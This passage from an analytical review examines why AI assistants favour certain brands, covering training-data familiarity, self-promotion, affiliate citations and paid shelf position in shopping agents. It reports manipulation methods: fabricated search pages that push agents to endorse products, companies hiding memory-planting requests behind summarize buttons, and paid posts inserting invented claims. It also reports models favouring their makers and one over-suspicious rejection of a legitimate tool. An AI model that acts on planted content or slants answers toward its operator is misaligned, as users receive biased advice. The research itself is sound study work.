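The fiduciary argument does not include a prediction about answers, so to test whether an operator has the conflict Lange describes, outsiders would need to know whether revenue or retention figures influence how the operator trains its models. In Google's case, the emails about query counts became public at an antitrust trial more than four years after they were written.

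## The case that models' own habits matter more than payment

An assistant can favor a large advertiser for reasons unrelated to advertising. Language models learn by predicting text, and that text mentions some brands far more often than others. If thousands of pages about headphones name the same three makers, a model will tend to name them too, even if it runs no search and nobody pays. People who hold the third view think such habits explain much of what critics blame on payment.

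### Brands the model already knows

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products and asked for a recommendation. One product on each list came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews, so a model with no preference would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked it in all 670 trials.

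The advantage shrank when the products differed. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3% lower, to win half the time. But that estimate averages three models whose results differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With larger rating advantages, Claude's figure leveled off at 42.5%, so a better rating alone was never enough for the invented brand to win half the time with Claude.

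In a further 14,395 trials, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in ranking, compared with 82.4% for rating, price and reviews, and 6.5% for position in the list. Chu and Hou conclude that brand works as a tiebreaker. The 1.2% can mislead because it depends on how much the products differ, and the researchers had made some of them far worse than others. Among products of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented brands 5.6. Someone shopping for headphones under $150 will often choose between products with similar prices and ratings, so brand can strongly affect the ranking they get.

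Shoppers rarely choose between one real brand and nine invented ones, though. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) studied which real brands come up in ordinary answers. They put 80 Italian questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. With web search on, the most popular fifth of brands came up 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

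Turning off web search barely changed the assistants' preference for popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. This is good evidence that the preference doesn't depend on the pages an assistant retrieves, though those pages could still cause it to replace one popular brand with another. Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could have, so the comparison is weaker for that model.

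The habit can also influence what the assistant reads. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, 45% of its mentions of the most popular brands were of brands it had named in its first search, before seeing any results. For the least popular brands, the figure was 7%.

In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank, with web search off, and changed only the names on one page. That page fell from an average rank of 3.21 under its true brand to 3.65 under an invented one. When the researchers put other companies' brands on the page, a very popular brand did no better than a less popular one. So popularity may mostly affect whether a model brings up a brand at all. Once the product page is in the model's context, any brand the model has encountered before may do about equally well.

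Models do not always recommend famous brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked six models without web search to name brands in five categories, repeating each request 40 times. The models never named Craftsman for cordless drills or L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. A market-research score for how readily a brand comes to mind predicted the models' recommendations poorly. Google search interest predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.63. Monaco and colleagues also measured popularity by Google searches, so the two studies are compatible. Models favor brands that people look up, which are not always the biggest or best known.

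### Models that recommend their own maker

Some of a model's habits benefit the company that built it. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own company and its competitors for work such as coding and mathematics. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores would have placed them, equivalent to one place higher in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models did this most. Benchmarks miss some of what makes a product good, so part of the gap may be deserved.

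In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoided benchmarks by having a user who is considering an investment in an AI company ask how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The answer should not depend on which company it is. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Self-promotion is therefore not universal, and a model may show it in one task but not another.

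A model's preference for itself also depends on what the operator tells it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had GPT-4o assign positive and negative words to "GPT" and "Gemini". On the ChatGPT website, 98% of its choices favored GPT. Through the API, without OpenAI's usual system prompt, the figure was 53%, close to chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers added a line telling the model it was ChatGPT. When they told it it was Gemini, almost every choice favored Gemini.

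*The Quiet Bundling*, an article about coding agents, describes a similar result with more practical consequences. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that call an AI model, and told it that OpenAI's software for this was faster and better documented than Anthropic's. The model still chose Anthropic's software 88% of the time inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but 16% of the time through the API. The article attributes the difference to Claude Code's built-in instructions, which include a guide to Anthropic's software. Developers using Claude Code could easily assume the model itself prefers Anthropic's software, when most of that preference came from how Anthropic set up the product.

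### A brand that rises from 40% to 42%

These experiments show that a brand can have a large advantage without paying for it, but they can't show that models' habits matter more than payment, because none of them included a payment. Companies that buy a lot of advertising also tend to be well known, so an assistant may have favored them long before they became its advertisers.

A model's habits could also affect which companies get to advertise. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested a model trained to judge how well an ad fits a search. When the researchers changed only the retailer's name in 2,000 pairs of searches and ads, the average relevance score ranged from 55.8% to 60.7% across retailers. In a relevance-weighted auction like ChatGPT's, that difference can decide who wins. If models favor the same companies in answers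 and in ad auctions, advertisers will be recommended more often than other companies even if ads have no effect on the answers.

Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that SE Ranking found 12,974 ChatGPT ads on July 23, 2026, and that the advertiser's brand appeared in 4.44% of the answers above them. Search Engine Land inferred that buying an ad doesn't seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer. But the survey has no figures from before the companies advertised, so it can't show whether the ads had an effect. If the same brands would have appeared in 2% of the answers without the ads, the ads more than doubled their presence, but if the figure would have been 6%, the ads reduced it.

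Suppose a headphone maker signs a deal with an assistant's operator, and the assistant then recommends its headphones in 42% of answers, compared with 15% for the average rival. If the assistant already recommended them in 40% of answers before the deal, almost all of the 27-point gap predates it. The deal seems to have added 2 points, so blaming it for the whole gap would overstate its effect. The maker would still benefit, because those 2 points mean 5% more recommendations.

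Assistants' answers vary a great deal from one run to the next, so even the 2-point difference between 1,000 answers before the deal and 1,000 after could easily be chance. In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong asked ChatGPT 132 product questions three times each and got highly consistent recommendations for only 12.1% of them.

ChatGPT may also have changed for other reasons. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the number of citations in ChatGPT's answers rose from 5.7 to 10.4 on December 1, 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced ads. Seer took this as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for advertising, but an ordinary update to ChatGPT's search could also have caused the increase.

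One remedy is to follow the same brand in assistants whose operators have no deal with it. Suppose its share there rose from 35% to 38% over the same period. The estimated effect of the deal is then

(42 − 40) − (38 − 35) = −1

percentage points, so the deal seems to have done nothing for the brand. If its share elsewhere had instead fallen from 35% to 30%, the estimate would be +7 points, because the deal would have kept the brand from falling with the rest. The same rise from 40% to 42% can therefore go with no effect or a fairly large one. The method assumes that, without the deal, the brand's share would have changed by the same amount in every assistant, which may not hold if one operator updates its model and the others don't.

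### Whether fame counts as payment

Critics can reply that companies buy their fame. Companies spend decades on advertising, sponsorship and free samples for reviewers, and some of the resulting articles end up in the text that models learn from. A model's preference for famous brands would then be a delayed result of those payments, though none of them went to the assistant's operator.

Malthouse and colleagues found that, across 82 brands, those that spent more on advertising tended to feature more prominently in the models' recommendations. Once the researchers also accounted for search interest and online discussion, advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction. But advertising works partly by getting people to search for a brand and talk about it, and controlling for these removes that part of its effect, so the result doesn't rule out that fame is bought. The spending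 figures also cover only one year, so the study can't measure how much of a brand's fame came from earlier campaigns.

Even if brands largely buy their fame, calling every preference for a famous brand a hidden incentive would be unhelpful. Nearly every product recommendation would then contain one, and no assistant could say which old campaign had influenced it. A commission-funded review in the training data is a harder case, because somebody was paid for that recommendation. But the model has no record of the payment, so it couldn't disclose that either.

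The other reply concerns self-promotion, which can benefit an operator without any payment. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) presents an economic model of a subscription service, such as Netflix, that offers both its own content and other companies'. The service pays the other companies a fixed fee, so it saves nothing when a subscriber watches its own content instead. It can still gain by recommending its own content, because this strengthens its position in the next fee negotiations. But it also has a reason to recommend whatever is best, since satisfied users are worth more to it. The bias can therefore favor either its own content or other companies', depending on which incentive is stronger.

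This second reply seems stronger to me than the first because operators can do something about self-promotion. OpenAI and Anthropic write the instructions that tell a model which company it belongs to, and they can test whether those instructions change its recommendations. If an operator finds such a bias and leaves it in place, it makes little sense to call it just a habit of the model.

### Telling a payment from a habit

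The cleanest test is to assign sponsors at random, as Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) did in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They designated a fifth of the eBooks in a catalogue as sponsored without telling the participants. Famous titles were as likely as obscure ones to be sponsored, so fame can't explain a consistent difference between sponsored and unsponsored books. Outsiders can't randomly assign real advertisers, but an operator could switch some deals off for randomly chosen users.

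Without an experiment, the timing and size of payments can help distinguish the effect of payment from a habit learned in training. An effect of payment should appear when a deal starts and fade when it ends, whereas a trained habit shouldn't change with the contract. The payment effect may also grow if the commission doubles from 4% to 8%. New brands offer another test, because a model that finished training before a company existed can't have learned to favor it. If an assistant still recommends the company far more often than similar newcomers, the cause must be something the assistant was given later, such as a web page, a merchant feed or an instruction, although these needn't involve payment.

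Running the same model through the API, without the operator's system prompt and tools, can show whether a preference comes from the model or the product, but this test alone doesn't show whether anyone paid for the preference. Anthropic didn't need a sponsor to include a guide to its own software in Claude Code, and a model may favor a tool provider because its training data contained many examples of that provider's code.

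All of these tests could miss a payment that influences a model through its training data. If a company pays for hundreds of favorable articles and the next model learns from them, a preference for the company will appear when that model is released, perhaps a year after the payment, and remain after the campaign ends. It will also show up through the API with web search off. To trace the preference to the company's payment, an auditor would need to know which articles were in the training data and who paid for them.

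## Do commercially interested sources change search-grounded answers?

A search-grounded answer usually links to some of its sources, so outsiders can count how many of them earn money when a reader buys something. Such sources are common, but showing that they change the recommendation is harder, because an assistant may cite pages it didn't use and leave out pages it did.

### A quarter of the links

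GetCited, a Berlin marketing agency, and its partner DataPulse Research wrote 3,334 English questions that people might ask before a purchase, such as "what pet insurance do experts recommend?" In April 2026, an analytics platform submitted them all to ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, and recorded the links in the answers. The researchers loaded each linked page in an automated browser and searched it for 22 markers of commercial content, including affiliate disclosures, notices of partner content and advertising labels. They also counted the shopping sections of several publishers, such as CNN Underscored, as commercial content.

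Rijo (2026) reports in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* that 25.4% of the 106,758 citations led to a page with a disclosed commercial interest. Of all citations, 21.4% led to pages with affiliate disclosures, 2.9% to partner content, 2.0% to shopping sections and 1.8% to pages with advertising labels. Some citations fell into more than one category.

| Assistant | Citations | Share leading to a page with a disclosed interest | Answers citing at least one such page | Answers built mostly on such pages |
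|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33,155 | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 21,028 | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 52,575 | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

ChatGPT's 91% mostly reflects how many sources it cites. Its answers had an average of 19 links that the researchers could match to a page, about twice as many as the other two assistants, so at least one was likely to be commercial. The last column better shows how far an answer could depend on commercial pages, and ChatGPT had the lowest figure there. The per-answer figures exclude the 16.9% of ChatGPT answers without a matched source, and Google showed an AI Overview for only 73% of the questions.

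The 25.4% figure includes repeat citations of the same page. If each page is counted only once, the share falls to 20.5%, so the assistants cited commercial pages more often, on average, than other pages.

Both figures contain some errors that raise them and others that lower them. The search for advertising labels matched unrelated phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans", and GetCited thinks removing these false matches could lower the total by a few points. The scan also missed pages that earn commissions but don't disclose them in a form the software could read, and the study could not measure how many.

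GetCited also has a commercial interest in a high figure, because it sells placements in the kind of comparison article that the study found assistants citing. The method is specific enough for others to repeat. DataPulse's publication in May used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

MarTech Series reports a much lower figure from Muck Rack, which sells public-relations software. In Muck Rack's May 2026 study, paid and advertorial content made up 0.3% of citations. The two results are compatible if Muck Rack counts a commission-funded buying guide as journalism.

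People also find affiliate pages through ordinary search, so a quarter of the links could be more or less than they would have seen without an assistant. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI answers are not always the more commercial option. In 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, Google's featured snippets, an older feature that displays an extract from a single page, linked to commercial sites more often than AI Overviews did. However, health questions may be a poor guide to shopping questions.

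### Ranked lists and sellers' own pages

Many pages that assistants cite are ranked lists, where a commercial interest can affect which products appear and in what order. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, analysed more than 100,000 answers from five assistants and found that ranked "best of" lists received about 21% of citations. In Evertune's *Key findings* (2026), which covers only heavily cited pages, lists of all kinds made up 50% of ChatGPT's citations, and ranked lists made up 58% of those.

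Some of the "best" lists that ChatGPT cites come from companies that rank their own products. Stan Ventures' *AI Assistants Keep Turning to “Best” Lists, New Study Shows* describes a review of more than 26,000 web addresses ChatGPT had cited. Glen Allsopp, a researcher at the marketing-software company Ahrefs, found that ChatGPT often relied on comparison articles, including self-promotional lists, when people asked for software, products or agencies.

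Estimates of how often assistants cite sellers' own pages vary widely, partly because researchers define those pages differently. Yext, a company that helps brands manage their online presence, puts the share at 86%. Russell reports in *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations* that Yext counted listings as well as websites that brands control. Websites alone accounted for 44%.

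Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, studied two million citations in answers about business software. The software companies' own pages made up 13.8% of Gemini's citations and 39.3% of ChatGPT's. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found a similar contrast for home internet in the United States, where providers' own websites received 16.8% of Gemini's citations and 64.3% of ChatGPT's. How often an assistant cites sellers therefore depends heavily on who built it. Kumar, Evertune, Yext, and Moore and Dunne's company all sell services related to AI visibility, which is a reason for caution about their figures.

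A link to a seller's own website shows the user whose page it is, and that page may be the best source for a price or a technical specification. A favourable article on a third-party site is harder to judge. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited third-party sites when they recommended Gymshark, Alo and Beyond Yoga for squat-proof leggings. A user would have to open those sites to learn whether the sites earned commissions from any of the three brands.

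### Pages that assistants read but don't cite

Chen and Koudas also sent 651 questions about home internet to the model behind ChatGPT through its API, which reveals the pages each search returned. On average, the search returned 26 pages and the answer cited three. Every page the model cited came from its search results.

The other 23 pages could still have influenced the answer. Among pages with the same position in the search results, lists had about half the odds of being cited and comparison articles about a third. Brands' own pages had higher odds than others. The model may therefore take its shortlist from a commission-funded comparison and then link to the makers' websites. Chen and Koudas didn't test for this, but GetCited's method would miss any such influence.

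An assistant may also mention a brand without drawing on any page. In ChatGPT's answers, no cited page supported 46% of the mentions of brands that the user had not named. Some of those mentions probably came from the model's memory, since it tends to name familiar brands, and others may have come from pages it read but didn't cite.

A cited page also seems to matter more when the model knows the brand less well. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a home internet provider, the odds that the answer named the provider were 4.2 times as high. For specialist business software from small companies, the odds were 39.7 times as high. These are correlations, and a vendor with good software may get both more reviews and more recommendations. But they suggest that a commission-funded review could do more for an obscure headphone maker than for a famous one. The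 study used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the ordinary ChatGPT website may behave differently.

### What generative engine optimization achieves

The first benchmark of generative engine optimization, published in 2024, tested changes to web pages on 10,000 queries. According to Kumar, adding quotations, statistics or citations made a page roughly 25 to 40% more visible in the answers. A later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, found that most such tactics didn't help and several did harm.

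Research on current assistants supports the later result. Chen and Koudas found that, across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages of the same website, those with the block received 3.4% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Popular websites use these blocks more often, so comparing pages across websites mixes the effect of the block with the effect of popularity. Moore and Dunne found the same pattern for several other recommended practices.

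Appearing in the search results matters far more for getting cited than the features of the page itself. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high ChatGPT's search returned them explained 32% of the variation in citations, compared with 2.8% for all the measured features of the pages themselves. Pages did better if a paragraph closely matched the questions people asked. A seller can write such a paragraph, but the assistant rewrites the question into new search queries each time, and two sets of queries for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%.

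*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested the next step, in which a model chooses between pages it has already received. The researchers, who work for the marketing-software company Sprinklr, gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one factor, and recorded which version each model cited first. They used invented brand names and swapped the order of the two versions. They tested 18 factors in 252,000 trials.

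The models nearly always cited the version that came first. They also cited reviews that stated a price more often, by odds of about six to one even in the model where this effect was weakest. Most models cited confident wording more often than hedged wording with the same facts. Every model cited neutral wording more often than promotional wording, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two or three.

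A gushing sales page therefore gains little from its tone, which is mildly reassuring. But many commission-funded reviews state prices, sound confident and compare products without gushing, as good independent reviews do. The experiment also can't show a change in recommendations, because both versions described the same product in most trials.

### Invented products on the live web

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles about invented subjects on real websites and questioned ten assistants every day. The articles contained claims that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could tell whether an answer had used them.

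Three assistants cited the articles about an invented product within a week. From then on, 36.4% of their answers cited the articles, but only 4.7% repeated any of the articles' distinctive claims. The gap was widest for Alibaba's Qwen, which cited the articles in 57.1% of answers and repeated a claim in 2.9%. For an invented concept, about which the web contained nothing else, eight assistants together cited the articles in 62.9% of answers and repeated a claim in 32.2%.

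In a further test with ten invented topics, including products, food and places, 32.4% of all answers cited the articles and 28.8% repeated a claim. Almost as many answers repeated a claim as cited the articles, compared with about one for every eight in an earlier test, so no fixed ratio can convert GetCited's 25.4% into an amount of influence. Repeated claims are also an imperfect measure of influence, because an article could lead an assistant to recommend a product without repeating its exact details.

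Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. The provider published 13 posts within about half an hour, and within another hour ByteDance's assistant Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its invented claims. A known payment therefore changed an answer, and the user would have seen only an ordinary link. However, this is a single case, and the topic had no competing information, whereas posts promoting a new pair of headphones would have to compete with thousands of existing reviews.

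### When a search agent endorses the promoted product

A stricter test is whether the assistant ends up recommending what a page promotes. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they chose a product or service to promote and replaced one to three of the ten search results with fabricated pages supporting it. They tested six kinds of manipulation and used another model to judge whether the answer recommended the product or service.

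The manipulation succeeded in 13.4% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the target and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, compared with 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. An operator could test for this weakness before release.

Apparent agreement between sources was especially persuasive. A single page posing as an authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases, several seemingly independent pages in 24.8%, and pages that also referred to one another in 37.2%. Adding distinct supporting sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not.

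Unconnected publishers of affiliate reviews may all recommend the same headphones because they earn more from them, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Since the reviews are genuine, even a model that has learned to spot fakes may have no reason to doubt them.

The researchers guaranteed that their pages would appear in the search results, so the success rates do not estimate how often manipulation reaches users. The rates also miss some effects. With the most successful kind of manipulation, 15.0% of the answers that did not endorse the target still shifted noticeably towards it.

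In resisting manipulation, an assistant might become so suspicious of commercial pages that it rejects good products along with bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed similar suspicion in a side experiment about add-on skills for AI agents, where it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases without any manipulation.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant's future answers. Many assistants store facts about a user between conversations, and a company that gets saved there as a trusted source could affect later answers on other subjects. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 distinct attempts to do this by 31 companies over 60 days. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and they hid the request to be remembered behind buttons that offered to summarize a page.

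Microsoft's count of attempts is good evidence that ordinary companies are willing to make them, but it doesn't show how many recommendations changed. The attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. When an attempt works, the answer may not link to the company responsible. Users can usually find the entry in the assistant's settings and delete it, if they think to look.

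### Publishers that operators pay or own

In a licensing deal, the operator pays the publisher. If an operator has paid for a newspaper's articles, its assistant might cite that newspaper more, either because the deal gives the assistant better access or because the operator wants to keep a partner happy.

OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) compared news publishers with and without a deal with OpenAI. In ChatGPT's answers, pages from publishers with a deal received 48% more citations, an average of 10.2 per page compared with 6.9, according to the companies' press release. Across seven AI platforms together, the gap was 46%.

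These figures don't show that the deals caused the extra citations. OpenAI may have chosen publishers whose articles assistants would cite anyway, and some publishers without a deal block its software from reading their pages. The best check would be to measure the same publishers' advantage on assistants whose operators have no deal with them. The combined figure doesn't isolate this because it includes ChatGPT, although the press release describes the effect as heavily concentrated on one platform. A small advantage on the other six would strengthen the case that the deals matter. Both companies sell services to people who want more publicity, so they too benefit from interest in the subject.

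A small study by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a UK think tank, shows why assistants need to be compared. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers to 100 news questions. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but that deal can't explain why Google's Gemini used the newspaper in 53% of its answers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that the Guardian's share of links to publishers was higher on Gemini than on ChatGPT, at 37% against 27%.

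Access affects which sources assistants use. The BBC blocks AI companies' software and did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers, while Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the questions that produced an overview. A licence could therefore increase a publisher's citations by letting the assistant read its articles, even if the assistant doesn't favour partners.

*Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) describes a larger gap, but in how often ChatGPT users follow links to publishers. Clickthrough rates can depend on how prominently the links appear and how well known the publishers are, so the gap is weak evidence about what the answers contain.

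Ownership may have a stronger effect than licensing. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu's assistant Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to websites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those websites received from other assistants. ByteDance's Doubao favoured its owner's websites by almost as much, and Tencent's Yuanbao also favoured its own. The companies earn nothing extra from a seller this way, but they gain visitors. They may also find their own websites easier to search. Citation counts can't be used to separate these explanations.

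### The missing experiment on affiliate pages

None of these studies tested affiliate reviews themselves. The experiments used invented products, fabricated pages or reworded reviews, while GetCited counted real affiliate pages without changing them. For commissions to affect answers, they have to change what publishers recommend, and those recommendations have to change what the assistant recommends. The experiments support the second step in principle but don't address the first.

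Researchers could test the second part by saving the pages that an assistant retrieves for "best headphones under $150" and giving the model different versions of them. One version would leave every page unchanged. Another would remove only the affiliate links and disclosures, to test whether these affect the answer at all. A third would replace the affiliate reviews with reviews of similar length, date and quality from publishers that earn no commission, and a fourth would omit the affiliate reviews. A run with no pages would show what the model recommends from memory.

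A test would work better with saved pages than with changes to the live web. After Liu and colleagues deleted their articles, some assistants kept citing them for days, so an answer given after a deletion may still depend on the deleted page.

If the third version changed the recommendations and the second didn't, the model would be repeating the publishers' choices without reacting to the links. The researchers would also need to record each product's price, quality and commission, since a change in brand alone doesn't show that the user lost anything. They would need about 1,400 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in one product's share of recommendations. They would also have to repeat the test for many products before drawing a general conclusion.

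Testing the first part would require help from publishers or shops. A shop could randomly vary its commission rates across similar products and see whether review sites changed their rankings. A sudden change in a large shop's rates would allow a weaker version of this test. If the headphones whose commission had fallen also dropped in the rankings, and later appeared less often in assistants' answers, researchers could trace the commission's effect from the shop to the user.

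## Do shopping agents favour sellers who pay for position or write for the agent?

A shopping agent usually chooses from a list ranked by a shop, and many shops sell places near the top. The effect of ranking is easier to test than that of affiliate commissions, because researchers can build an imitation shop, shuffle the products and record what the agent buys. Such experiments don't include real payments, but they can show how much a paid position would affect the agent's purchases.

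### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in ACES, a simulated shop that looks much like Amazon. The agent received a screenshot of eight products of the same kind, such as mousepads or toilet paper, in two rows of four. The researchers told it the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to pick something suitable for a typical person. It then put one product in the cart and gave its reasons. It could not scroll, open a listing or read reviews.

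For every trial, the researchers shuffled the products, changed each one's price, rating and number of reviews by random amounts, and put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four of them. They gave one untagged product an "Overall Pick" badge, which signals that the shop endorses it, and another a notice that only a few were left. Because the "Sponsored" tags were assigned at random, any consistent difference in how often the agent bought tagged and untagged products came from the tag.

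Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. To separate the influences on those choices, the researchers used a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose from a set of options. It gives each product j a score:

V(j) = β(position) + β(tags) + β(price) × ln price + β(reviews) × ln reviews + β(rating) × rating + θ(j)

Each β is a coefficient that measures how much one feature matters to the agent. The term θ(j) covers everything about the product that stays the same between trials, such as its brand. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

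P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(8))]

A product with a higher score therefore takes a larger share of the choices, but no product is certain to win. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability p, the new probability is

p′ = p × exp(β) / (1 − p + p × exp(β))

The sponsored tag cut a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a coefficient of −0.135), 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect in the other direction, raising a 10% chance to 24.3% for Claude, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini.

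The penalty for being sponsored was small compared with the effect of ordinary product information. All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, and an extra 0.1 stars in rating more than offset the sponsored tag.

The badge result is more worrying. The researchers in ACES assigned the badge at random, so it was unrelated to quality, yet the agents still favoured products that had it. Qiu and Mei take this as a sign that agents may discount conventional ad labels while giving extra weight to signals that look organic or authoritative. A real shop chooses which products to endorse. If it endorsed the products that earned it the most money, the agent would see an endorsement and no ad label. The experiment doesn't show that any shop does this.

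### What a labelled ad in the top row would buy

An advertiser who buys a sponsored listing gets the tag and the position together, so the two coefficients have to be added. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the second row to the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the sponsored tag subtracts 0.135. The total is 1.089, and exp(1.089) is about 2.97. A product with a 10% chance in the second row would therefore have a chance of

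0.10 × 2.97 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 2.97) ≈ 0.25

or 25%, in the top row with the label. Without the label it would be 27%. An agent can thus penalize advertising and still buy the advertised product far more often, because it reacts more strongly to where the product is than to the notice that somebody paid to put it there.

The effect of position differs by model. Being in the top row helped products much less with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the tag cancelled most of that benefit. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, GPT-4.1 favours the left columns, Claude the centre and Gemini the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

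The effects also appeared when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of the same eight products, like one a shop might send through an API. Each entry had a field showing whether the product was sponsored. The table shows what would happen to a product with a 10% chance of selection. The product moves from the second row to the first on the web page, and from last place to first in the list. The last two columns come from applying the formula above to the published coefficients.

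| Model and format | With the sponsored tag only | With the better position only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, web page | 8.9% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1, web page | 8.0% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, web page | 7.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, API list | 5.4% | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, API list | 1.8% | 24.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, API list | 8.9% | 14.1% | 12.7% |

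With GPT-4.1 and an API list, a product in a paid first place would fall from 10% to 5% if the ad were labelled, but rise to about 25% if it were not. A seller would therefore have a strong reason to prefer a shop or tool that left the label out. Pouryousef and colleagues found explicit sponsored labels on fewer than a tenth of the ads in tool replies, so unlabelled ads may well be the common case. Gemini favoured the third position in the list, and neither the label nor first place had a statistically reliable effect on its choices.

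The calculation probably understates the gain for some advertisers because it assumes the product is already on the page. If an agent looks only at the first page of results, a pair of headphones on the fifth page has almost no chance of being chosen, and an ad can move it to the first. But the calculation could also overstate the gain, because it treats all other products as unchanged when several sellers may be paying for the same row.

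A user can reduce the effect. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference to Claude or GPT-4.1. When the instructions also said that the customer was price-sensitive, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by between 81% and 165%, depending on the model. Under those instructions, the "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all of its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1, and a labelled ad in the top row would have raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 13% with either model. In trials the same month with the ordinary instructions, the ad would have raised it to 22% with Claude and 19% with GPT-4.1. Asking for the "best headphones under $150" may not reduce the effect in the same way, because it sets a limit without saying that cheaper is better.

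### Whether newer models still care about position

All three models in the main experiment have since been replaced, and ACES shows that replacing a model can change which products it chooses. During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one. The preview slightly disfavoured the top row, but the finished version clearly favoured it. Some products gained or lost a quarter of all purchases, although nothing about them had changed. The most frequently chosen toilet paper brand switched from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. An advertiser who had paid for the top row throughout would have seen sales jump because the model had changed, even though the ad had not.

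A later poster from the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that sponsored tags lower a product's chance of selection, platform endorsements raise it, and position effects differ between models. The poster gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether a labelled ad would still take a product from 10% to 25%.

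Other researchers have found smaller position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a panel of models chose between five hotels. The models recommended the second hotel on the list 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. Most of the models hardly reacted to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. A hotel chain that paid for first place would therefore gain much more from some agents than from others.

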